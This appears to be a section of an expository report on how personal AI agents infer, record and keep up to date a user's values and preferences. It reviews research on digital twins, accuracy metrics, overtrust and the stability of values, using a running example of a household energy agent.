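The participants were more impressed than these scores suggest. In one part of the interview, they saw unlabelled answers from four AI personas to five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. They rated each answer on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

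| What the persona used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Views opposite to the person's | 35% |

A rating of 77 per cent doesn't mean that 77 per cent of the answers were right, since even the persona with random values scored 51, partly because its answers were often pleasant and general. With 20 people, the gap between the chat-based and questionnaire personas is too small to show much. The chat-based persona also had an advantage, because it could copy how people wrote as well as what they believed, and the ratings combined the two. Given that advantage, the questionnaire persona did well with only 19 numbers.

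Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's predictions. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the model's. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, but a participant could hold that opinion even if the model had predicted their own answers badly.

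Explanations can also make a wrong prediction persuasive. The man whose concern for national security the model had missed began to agree, after reading its explanation, that he didn't really think about the subject. If the researchers had asked him only whether the prediction seemed fair, they might have counted an error as a success, so they treat perceived and actual alignment separately.

### Inferring versus asking

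Inferring broad values from conversation may not save effort. The 57 questions take only a few minutes, compared with 3.3 hours of chat in the study. If Lena talks to her agent anyway, the conversation takes no extra time, but she still has to find and correct its mistakes. The case for inference is stronger for the many small preferences that no questionnaire covers, such as how warm she likes the house when family stay.

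Lena's chats also contain many details about her circumstances, which the questionnaire leaves out, but they may never touch on some of her values, while the questionnaire covers all 19. Software should record "no evidence" for those missing values instead of a low score.

People may be more candid in conversation than in questionnaires. One participant said that people can answer questionnaires in ways that make themselves feel better, and that he had unintentionally revealed his wish to be rich in his chats. But candid remarks aren't always accurate. Lena was sincere when she said "I don't care what it costs" on a freezing night, but the remark poorly describes how she handles money.

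Questionnaires produce errors too. Some participants had misread questions, and one worried that wanting a "secure and stable" country sounded politically conservative. These errors also make the questionnaire an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. Participants answered it only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent their own answers would be from one day to another. Still, people can see the questions they are answering, whereas an inferred entry may affect an agent's decisions for months before anyone notices it.

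The most practical approach is to use inference to find a good question and then ask it. The test by Kim and colleagues supports this, since models that struggled to infer a preference could usually satisfy it once they knew it. The question should be about a decision. If the agent asks Lena whether she values comfort over cost, she may agree without thinking about tariffs. A better question is, "Your sister is coming on Friday. Should I keep the house warmer than usual, even if it costs more?"

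Asking about every guess would be tiresome, so the agent should consider how much harm a mistake would do. It can act on a guess about how long Lena likes her messages to be, because she will notice a mistake and can easily correct it. It should ask before letting a guess affect her choice of tariff. If she confirms that she wants the house warmer on nights when her sister stays, that is a declared preference, and the agent has no reason to keep the guess "values comfort over cost".

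## How closely an agent given a profile matches the person

Lena has confirmed that she wants a warmer house on nights when her sister stays, and her agent now has that entry in her profile. The agent may still fail to use the entry, apply it on the wrong night, or do what most people would want instead. Researchers have measured how closely agents match several thousand real people, mostly by having agents answer survey questions in a person's place and comparing the two sets of answers.

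### Three ways to condition a model

The simplest method puts the whole profile into the model's input. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, attitudes to money and other topics, and held back some of the answers as a test. They then gave GPT-4.1 mini the remaining answers in several forms to create digital twins, which are agents that each answer as one real person.

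| What the model received | Accuracy on the held-back answers |
|---|---|
| All the other answers as text | 71.7% |
| The same answers as JSON | 70.5% |
| The text, with an instruction to reason first | 70.4% |
| A short summary | 68.0% |

Text and JSON differ by about one point, so a developer can choose between them for other reasons, such as how easily Lena can edit the file. The summary scored nearly four points lower, but a better summary may lose less. In a later test of the same twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replaced about 128,000 characters of questions and answers with 13,000 characters of statements and scores, including how each score compared with other people's. The twins performed about as well with the shorter profile.

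*MAPLE* uses retrieval, which gives the model only the entries that seem relevant. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone on which an agent can receive either a user's full activity log or a limited number of snippets chosen by semantic search. Retrieval keeps the input short, but the model can't use an entry that the search misses.

Training changes the model itself. Researchers usually train a model on many people's profiles and answers, then give it a new person's profile. Li and colleagues also describe steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs to shift its apparent personality. Lena can correct a prompt by editing a line, but a model trained on her data would need retraining. This is a good reason to train only on entries that are unlikely to change.

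### Agreement, correlation and consistency

Raw agreement measures how close an agent's answers are to the person's. For questions with separate options, it is the share of answers that match exactly. For numerical scales, Toubia and Peng's teams both use

accuracy = 1 − |agent's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

so an agent that answers 6 where the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83.

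Correlation across people measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers than others have agents that also gave higher answers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the agents' answers have no linear relationship to the people's answers.

Normalised accuracy accounts for the way people don't always answer the same question the same way. Researchers ask the same people the same questions again, usually about two weeks later, and divide the agent's accuracy by how accurately people reproduced their own answers.

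Suppose a network operator asks Lena, Omar and two neighbours to rate slower car charging on a scale from 1 to 7. They answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. When asked again, they reproduce their answers with an accuracy of 0.95. One developer's agents all answer 4, while another developer's agents answer 5, 6, 6 and 7.

| | Raw agreement | Normalised accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that all answer 4 | 0.92 | 96% | None |
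| Agents that answer 5, 6, 6 and 7 | 0.67 | 70% | 1.0 |

The first set scores very well on agreement although it contains no information about any individual. The second set ranks the four people correctly but shows Lena as mildly supporting a plan she mildly opposes. An operator could use the second set to find the households most willing to try slower charging. If an agent were filling in the form for Lena, the first set would serve her better.

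In real data too, a fuller profile can greatly raise the correlation across people while barely changing accuracy. When Peng and colleagues asked people how much they felt a lack of control, agents with only demographic facts had an accuracy of 0.892 and agents with full profiles had 0.907, but the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555.

Normalised accuracy also needs to be compared with random guessing. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 71.7 per cent and people reproduced their own answers with 81.7 per cent accuracy, so the twins' normalised accuracy was about 88 per cent. But random guessing scored 59.2 per cent on the same questions, which is about 72 per cent when normalised. The twins' score was about 56 per cent of the way from random guessing to people's own consistency.

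A correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across questions instead of across people. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly that homes should be safe than that energy bills should rise. An agent that has learned this general pattern will give answers that correlate highly with Lena's, even if it has no information about her.

### What two hours of interview added

The most detailed comparison of profile types is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,052 American adults each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story, family, work and views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two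 weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The study first appeared in 2024, and the researchers reran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5 for the latest version. Each agent received one kind of profile. Agents given survey answers never saw the answer they had to predict, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that were too close to something in the interview. The table shows exact matches on the remaining 150 questions. The last column divides each figure by how consistent people's own answers were.

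| Profile | Raw agreement | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody (no agent) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Compared with always picking the most popular answer, giving an agent a person's age, sex, race and similar facts added about one point, an interview or a long survey added ten, and the interview and survey together added 13.5. The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent for interviews, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a normalised score, not the share of answers the agents got right.

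Agents given a paragraph someone had written about their own background and personality predicted that person's survey answers no better than a rule that ignores the individual. This matters for files such as USER.md, because a short self-description seems to be weak evidence about opinions it doesn't mention. A file about how Lena likes her messages written might still work well for writing messages.

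Interviews helped partly because people answered survey questions in passing. The transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Interview agents did better on background, work, religion, class and well-being, while survey agents did better on attitudes.

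An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, agreement between agent and person fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Agreement was 68.7 per cent when the agents were given bullet-point summaries that removed people's turns of phrase, so the agents relied much more on what people said than on how they said it.

Richer profiles also improved predictions of the Big Five personality traits. With demographic facts alone, the agents' scores correlated 0.73 with people's own, but their average error of 0.65 points on the five-point scale was no better than giving everyone the sample's average. Interviews cut the error to 0.57, survey answers to 0.49 and the combination to 0.47. When people took the test a second time, their scores differed from their first by an average of 0.30. The agents never saw answers about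 the trait they were predicting.

Park and colleagues raised agreement further by training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and answers. With interviews and surveys, the trained model scored 75.2 per cent, up from 69.0 without training. With demographic facts instead, it scored only 62.2. The model had seen in training how other people answered the same questions used in the test. Lena's agent will rarely have such answers to learn from when a supplier introduces a new tariff.

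These are the best results so far for agents that stand in for particular people, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, and another holds shares in it, although they collected the data before the company existed. The original preregistered plan did not include the survey and combined agents. All the participants were American, and all the interviews were in English.

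### The same people, new questions

Toubia and colleagues' test did not settle whether their twins could handle subjects unlike anything in the profile. Peng and colleagues, an overlapping team, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring by algorithm, sharing news, privacy and luxury goods. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

| Profile | Raw agreement | Correlation across people |
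|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, the model's own answer | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full profile, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Expanding the profiles from 14 facts to over 500 answers did not significantly improve agreement. It did raise the correlation, so the full profiles helped distinguish people from one another, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20. The digital twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no profile than to those of the people they represented.

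The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the earlier answers, but ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the best overall result, a correlation of 0.23. Twins did better on questions about personality, conflict and helping others than on questions about politics or those where one answer sounds more respectable than another.

The profiles are part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles plus up to 650 other people's answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and reasoning apparently contain only modest information about, for example, whether they would accept targeted advertising.

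### Why the average answer is hard to beat

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed these two datasets and two others to find out what the agents had predicted. They divide each answer into parts. Suppose people on average rate slower charging at 60 out of 100 and Lena rates it at 35, a deviation of −25. If she rates most things about 5 points lower than other people do, that tendency accounts for −5. The other −20 is specific to charging, though some of it may be noise that would vanish if she answered again next month.

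Because Toubia and colleagues had asked some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate how large each part is.

| Source of people's deviations from the average answer | Share of the variation | How much of it the twins recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | About a third |
| Lasting views on the particular question | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | Not predictable |

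More than half of the difference between people's answers is stable and specific to the question, and the digital twins missed nearly all of it. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of this part, so the twins' errors can't be mainly due to people answering inconsistently.

Predicting the average human answer for everyone scored higher than the agents in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. An agent couldn't use this method on a new question because it requires other people's answers, but the comparison shows that a high agreement score is poor evidence that an agent has captured anything personal. The agents did capture something personal, because their predictions were weakly related to how each person differed from the average, and this relationship nearly disappeared when Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants.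 Training made the spread of the agents' answers more human-like but weakened this relationship.

This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose best agents beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The most likely explanation is that their profiles were closer to the questions being tested. Their survey agents had a person's answers to many other questions from the same survey, and the interviews covered work, family and politics, which the survey also covers. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within *Twin-2K-500*. The twins recovered about a quarter of people's lasting, question-specific views on ten questions about government policy, probably because the profiles included party and ideology, but almost none on the other 29 questions.

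The newer model may also explain some of the gap, but perhaps not much. The normalised score for interviews was about 85 per cent in the original study, which used GPT-4o, and is about 87 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. The two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions, so the comparison is rough. Running a current model on Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes would be a better test.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve its predictions of individuals on Psych-201, a collection of behavioural tests. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mainly test whether digital twins can predict people's behaviour, rather than whether they can replace some of the people in a study.

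Lena's profile should contain entries closely related to the decisions her agent will make. The agent would probably learn more about charging her car from three answers about when she needs it than from 300 about her personality.

### Choices with something at stake

An agent that acts for Lena has to make choices, and profiles have helped less with predicting choices than with predicting opinions. Park and colleagues' participants played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents given demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and agents given interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. When people played again, their choices were fairly consistent, differing by 0.21, which left some room for better predictions.

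The agents' choices came closer to maximizing earnings than people's did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding the social value orientation measure, in which people divide points with a stranger.

Toubia and colleagues saw a related pattern in classic experiments on reasoning. About 45 per cent of people, but only 4 per cent of twins, refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 per cent risk. In a guessing task with one best strategy, all the twins chose it, compared with about 30 per cent of people. These differences are errors if the agent is answering a survey as Lena, but if it is choosing her tariff, she may be glad that its arithmetic is better than hers, as long as it keeps her attitude to risk.

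Two tests on simulated phones are closer to a personal agent's everyday work. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 3,051 events from the life of an invented user and 130 vague requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent could identify the restaurant from the history, but had to ask the user, played by a language model, for the time and the number of guests.

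Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6 per cent of the required actions but got every detail right in only 47.7 per cent of tasks. It satisfied 76.3 per cent of the requirements it could work out from the history and 51.3 per cent of those it had to ask about. It asked for fewer than half of the details that only the user could provide, and about a third of its requests were unnecessary or repeated. Telling agents to clarify first made them ask more questions and succeed more often, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary.

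Chen and colleagues found similar failures. Agents that handled clear instructions well scored below 50 per cent when they had to infer preferences from a log or decide whether to step in. On the personalised tasks, 93.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors involved failing to clarify something or satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Both tests used invented users with consistent habits, so real people could be harder to serve. Any measure that counts completed bookings would treat a restaurant booking for the wrong number of guests as a success.

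### Twelve people and their energy agents

In all these studies, researchers built the agents and then scored them. Fell instead let people help build their own agents, which should catch many of the errors. His 12 participants varied in age, finances and experience with AI, and each began with a description GPT-5 had written from their questionnaire answers.

In an online interview of about an hour, each participant corrected and expanded the description. Participants wanted it to include caring responsibilities, health conditions and, in one case, a preference for beautiful windows over a warm house. They then gave their own views on three energy scenarios and read their agent's. Where the two differed substantially, software used the participant's comments to update the description, and the agent gave its views again.

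In a later survey, Fell tested people and agents separately on new scenarios. Of the twelve participants, ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. None of them had seen their agent's answers to the new scenarios.

Agreement on those scenarios was mixed. The agents never chose "neither" and took strong positions more often than the people did. When the response was a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. A person and their agent took opposite strong positions in only one case. The agents matched people best where the people mostly agreed with one another, as one would expect if a model supplies a typical answer and the profile changes it only slightly.

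Corrections didn't always carry over to new cases. The agents kept favouring a social tariff, which gives poorer households cheaper energy, until their descriptions said explicitly that the person preferred other kinds of help. After one participant's description was corrected in this way, the agent opposed a proposal involving a social tariff in the later survey, but the participant was now neutral. The correction had fixed the agent's answer to one scenario, but it also led the agent to apply a single opinion as a general rule.

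### How taking part can produce overtrust

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests four reasons why people trusted their agents more than the later answers justified.

The first is limited testing. Participants saw only three scenarios, and the agent could revise its poor answers, so most people ended with the impression that it matched them well. The interview did not show them which subjects the test had left out.

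The Barnum effect may also have contributed. People tend to accept vague, flattering statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, especially if they believe someone wrote the statements specifically for them. This may also help explain why Yun's participants gave middling ratings to a persona with random values.

People also tend to overvalue things they helped to make (the IKEA effect), and some participants may have endorsed answers that made them look considerate. One participant liked the idea of a social tariff that varied by time of day because it would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead raised the concern that poorer households might struggle to shift their use, and the participant said it had cleverly captured everything they wanted.

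That example shows why fidelity is hard to define when people are still making up their minds. An agent and a person can come to agree because either or both change. Another participant opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that they really objected to control by somebody else. The agent may have helped this person think, or it may have talked them into a view, and a satisfaction score would be high in both cases.

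No user could have spotted the common pattern, because each saw only their own agent. If thousands of households used such agents, and they all tended to favour slower charging when renewable power is scarce, a network operator could mistake the model's tendency for public support.

A sample of twelve is too small to show how common any of this is, and Fell reports his counts as illustrations. He coded the interviews alone, used one model, and cannot share the data because they are so personal. The participants answered the new scenarios only once, so some mismatches may reflect people's own inconsistency, and a normalised score can't be calculated. The study also had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help. High trust and mixed agreement occurred together after people took part, but the study can't show that taking part caused the trust. In the paper's title, Fell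 claims only that participation "may" do so.

Fell suggests showing people where an agent has not been tested, limiting it to decisions on which it has matched them, and presenting it as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy. Most of his participants wanted an agent that would advise them first and act only with permission.

Lena could test her own agent in a similar way. She would decide what to do in ten new charging situations before seeing its answers, and give the same ten to a second agent with no profile. If both agents match her eight times, the test shows no benefit from her profile. Ten situations are too few to settle much, though, since eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. She would learn more by adding situations as they come up.

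## How stable the recorded values, traits and preferences are

If Lena tests her agent again next year and it matches fewer of her decisions, she may have changed or answered carelessly on one of the two days, and the agent may be no worse than before. An agent that treats every new answer as a change of mind will keep rewriting her profile, but one that ignores new answers will rely on an outdated profile if she does change.

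### Four kinds of difference

Suppose Lena answers the 57-item values questionnaire a second time and some of her scores differ. Researchers distinguish four things that people would ordinarily call "change".

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Lena misreads an item, though nothing about her has changed |
| Rank among other people | Lena used to score higher than Omar on care for nature and now scores lower |
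| Group average | After a very hot summer, everybody's score for nature rises by half a point |
| Order of one person's own values | Lena now puts self-direction above security |

Researchers usually measure stability with the retest correlation, which they get by giving the same people the same questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that people kept their positions relative to one another. Few people change much in two weeks, so a low correlation over that period mostly reflects measurement error. Over several years, a low correlation reflects both error and change.

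A group's average on a trait and its members' ranks can change independently. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* compared 244 students' traits in their first and sixth years. Average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift, and the retest correlation was only 0.50, so students' ranks had also changed. Average openness hardly changed, but its retest correlation was 0.62, so a steady average can hide considerable change in individuals.

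An agent acting for Lena mostly needs the order of her own values, which a retest correlation doesn't measure. If everybody's score for nature rose by half a point, the correlation would stay at 1, but nature would overtake self-direction in Lena's list. There is less research on order within a person. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* (Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues, 2016) found that about 90 per cent of 234 Spanish adolescents kept a consistent pattern of traits from age 12 to 15, although their ranks among their peers were only moderately stable. That is encouraging, but the study measured traits, not values.

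### How much error one score contains

Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* that measures of internal consistency, such as Cronbach's alpha, are a poor substitute for testing people again. They retested people after 13 days. A short gap like this gives the test-retest reliability needed to work out the error in Lena's scores.

Suppose that people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a short-interval retest correlation of 0.75. A quarter of the variation is then error, and

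standard error = 0.8 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.4

If Lena could answer many times without changing or remembering her answers, about two-thirds of her scores would fall within 0.4 of their average.

The difference between two of Lena's value scores is affected by the error in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Her scores for personal security (+1.33) and self-direction of action (+1.00) are 0.33 apart, which is less than that standard error. The 95 per cent range for the true difference runs from about −0.8 to 1.4. With no other information about her, the chance that security truly ranks above self-direction of action is roughly 72 per cent, and the chance that it ranks above care for nature is about 88 per cent.

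Repeating the questionnaire reduces the error slowly. Lena would need to take it about a dozen times before a gap of 0.33 exceeded the error, and by then her values might have changed. Her agent would do better to treat the top two values as tied and ask her about decisions in which they conflict, such as whether it may override her settings to keep the car ready.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.75 are only illustrative. Personal security is one of the less consistent scales in the questionnaire, so its error is probably larger than the error for nature. But if a good mood raises Lena's answers on both values, that part of the error cancels when she compares them.

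### Traits over the years

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years between tests. The average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Longer gaps gave lower correlations, and extrapolating from the same studies gives only about 0.25 between ages 20 and 60.

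Studies published since 2005 suggest that stability levels off earlier, at around 25. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* found that stability rose over two and a half years of college. Students' average self-ratings didn't change, but the correlations between successive surveys grew. A trait score from a 19-year-old therefore needs checking sooner than one from a 50-year-old. It is less clear whether stability falls again in old age, and *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier studies disagreed.

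Group averages change too slowly to affect a profile much. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rose by 0.48. When rises and falls are added together, conscientiousness changed the most of the five traits, but only by about 0.026 standard deviations a year. With a retest correlation of 0.75, the error in a single score is half a standard deviation, so two years of average change would be about a tenth of the error.

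But people may wait too long to review their trait entries. In the same paper, 887 Americans rated the five traits among the things that change least over a lifetime. They expected self-esteem and life satisfaction to change more, but in the survey data the traits changed about as much as those two did.

### Values over the years

Values look less stable than traits. The Australian study *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* retested 2,875 adults on 20 values after two years, and 2,424 of them on 15 narrow traits. The table's last column converts each correlation into the chance that two randomly chosen people keep the same order, assuming scores follow a bell curve. That chance would be 50 per cent if the first scores were unrelated to the second.

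| Entry | Two-year correlation | Chance that two people keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Care for nature | 0.67 | 73% |
| Self-direction of action | 0.52 | 67% |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 65% |
| Average of 20 values | 0.55 | 69% |
| Average of 15 traits | 0.75 | 77% |

Measurement error causes part of this instability. Dividing a long-interval correlation by a short-interval one gives a rough estimate of how stable people's true positions were. If the short-interval correlation were 0.75 for every value, the estimate would be 0.89 for nature and 0.61 for personal security. But the Australians chose their most and least important values from sets of five instead of rating portraits, so the short-interval correlation for that survey may well differ from 0.75 and vary between values.

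Values also tend to be more stable in people who consider them important, which the averages don't show. Among people who gave nature little weight (around the 20th percentile), its two-year correlation was 0.41, but among those who gave it a lot (around the 80th percentile), it was 0.90. Across all the values, the average correlation at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for traits. The researchers suggest that people act on their important values more often and that acting on a value strengthens it. Lena's high score for nature is therefore likely to last.

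Security and benevolence didn't follow this pattern clearly, perhaps because social norms push everybody to act on them. So Lena's agent should check the value at the top of her list before the others. Values may be even less stable than this evidence suggests, because only 39 per cent of those who took the first survey completed the last, and they were older and cared more about security and rules than those who dropped out.

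*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* covers a longer period, following a German panel from 1990, when its members were 21 on average, to their mid to late forties. It groups values into the four broad divisions of Schwartz's circle. The correlation between one survey and the next rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for conservation and from 0.43 to 0.64 for self-enhancement, with between 878 and 3,289 people in each comparison. Values, like traits, seem to become more stable with age, although fewer studies have tracked values over time.

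### Preferences that form when someone asks

Anyone who uses a questionnaire to record people's values assumes that they held those values before they answered. This assumption is riskier for specific preferences, because people sometimes work out what they prefer only when asked, and how the question is asked affects their answer.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). A typical pair looks like this:

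- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. People often chose the safer bet but, when they priced each bet separately, put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a fixed preference should put the higher price on the bet they prefer. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but their experiments reproduced it.

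Lena's agent could cause the same reversal by asking her on Monday which of two tariffs she prefers and on Friday how much each would be worth to her. If her profile kept only the answers, she would seem to have changed her mind. The provenance of each preference should therefore include the question she was asked and the options she saw.

Some preferences are more stable than this. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Lichtenstein and Slovic expect people to construct a preference when the options are unfamiliar, when their aims conflict, or when they have to turn a feeling into a number. Lena's 60 per cent rule is fairly stable because she knows her car and her morning drive. Choosing a tariff whose price changes every half hour could involve all three difficulties, so the agent could ask her about it in two different ways. If her answers conflict, it should record that she has no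 settled preference yet, since averaging them would hide the conflict.

### Moral choices that change within two weeks

People sometimes change their answers to hard moral questions even when the wording stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over about two weeks, and only the order of presentation changed. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when they found a question difficult or took longer to answer it.

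People's moral values probably did not change and change back within two weeks. Some of the switches were probably slips, and asking again will correct only those. Others may have come from people who could not rank the two patients at all.

Suppose Lena gives her usual answer to a hard question 85 per cent of the time. An agent that asks once will record the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time. If it asks three times and takes the majority, the error falls to about 6 per cent, provided she doesn't just repeat what she remembers saying. Asking three times makes sense for instructions about medical care but would be excessive for charging a car. The agent could also easily record how long she took, because a slow answer is a sign that she may answer differently next time.

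### Experiences that change the person

Asking someone the same questions again can show that they have changed, but not how a future event will change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that, for this reason, people cannot make some choices by planning in the ordinary way. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child.

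Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to their own preferences. Paul objects that before having a child, Lena can't know what being her child's parent would be like, so she can't assign it a value by imagining it. Paul also objects that becoming a parent may change the preferences by which she would judge it. Lena might therefore judge the outcome differently after the birth than her earlier profile would suggest, and it isn't obvious which set of preferences should guide the choice.

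One reply is that Lena could use surveys of parents, or the testimony of friends who resemble her, to estimate how satisfied she is likely to be, even if she can't imagine the experience. Paul accepts that such evidence exists but thinks that relying on it alone would alienate Lena from her own choice, since she would be treating herself as just another statistical case. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. Paul's objection has less force for an agent's smaller decisions. Lena may want to choose parenthood for her own reasons and still be happy for the agent to use averages when it estimates how much charge new parents need.

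In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew keeps decision theory but gives weight to a person's past, present and future preferences. Suppose Lena may soon have a child and has to choose a car to lease for four years. These are her scores for two cars, from 0 to 1.

| | Lena now | Lena as a parent | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Large car | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

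With equal weights, the large car scores higher, and the small car does so only if Lena's present preferences get more than 70 per cent of the weight. The method makes the disagreement between Lena's present and future preferences explicit, but it needs an estimate of the future scores, and Paul says Lena cannot get one by imagining them. It also needs weights, which Lena should set.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often grow into a new value over years, by practising it before they fully hold it. For example, someone might take a music class because they don't yet love the music but want to. This suggests that a profile should record what a person is trying to care about separately from what they care about now. An agent that inferred the student's tastes only from past behaviour would keep steering them back to the old ones.

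Paul's argument shows only that past data about Lena can't settle in advance whether parenthood will change her values a great deal. Her agent can still recognise the occasions when many entries may go out of date at once. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of value change in adults: events in society such as wars and pandemics, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. An agent could learn of most life events from a calendar or a conversation and then ask which old entries still apply.

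### Expiry dates and repeated questions

An expiry date limits how long an agent relies on an entry without checking it. In the invented record in the section on profile files, Lena's security score expires after two years and her charging rule after six months. The Australian results suggest that two years is reasonable for a strongly held value such as her concern for nature, but rather long for personal security. A trait score from a 50-year-old could have a later expiry date. There is no comparable evidence for charging rules, and a change in Lena's circumstances is a better reason to check one than the fact that six months have passed.

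When Lena answers again, the new score will differ from the old one partly by chance. On the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the change is again 0.57, so only a change of more than about 1.1 is clear at the 95 per cent level. Suppose her score for nature falls from +0.67 to 0. If her overall average stayed the same, two answers each one step lower would be enough to cause this. Her agent shouldn't conclude that she has stopped caring about nature, and the average of the two scores, 0.33, is a safer estimate than either. For her score to fall to −0.67, her answers to the three items would have to drop by a total of four steps, which would justify asking her what has changed.

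### Recent evidence and old records

For habits that software observes every day, a common method is to move the estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest observation − old estimate)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old evidence loses weight. Suppose an agent has no declared rule and estimates Lena's preferred morning charge at 60 per cent. The table compares what happens if she asks for 90 per cent once, because of a long drive to a dentist, and if she wants it every day from now on.

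| | After one morning at 90% | After five mornings at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 63% | 72% |
| a = 0.3 | 69% | 85% |

The slower setting handles the dentist appointment well but a new job badly, and the faster one does the opposite. No single setting can distinguish the two, but Lena can say in one sentence which it is. The method also doesn't suit a declared rule, because a charge of 69 per cent is wrong for both kinds of morning.

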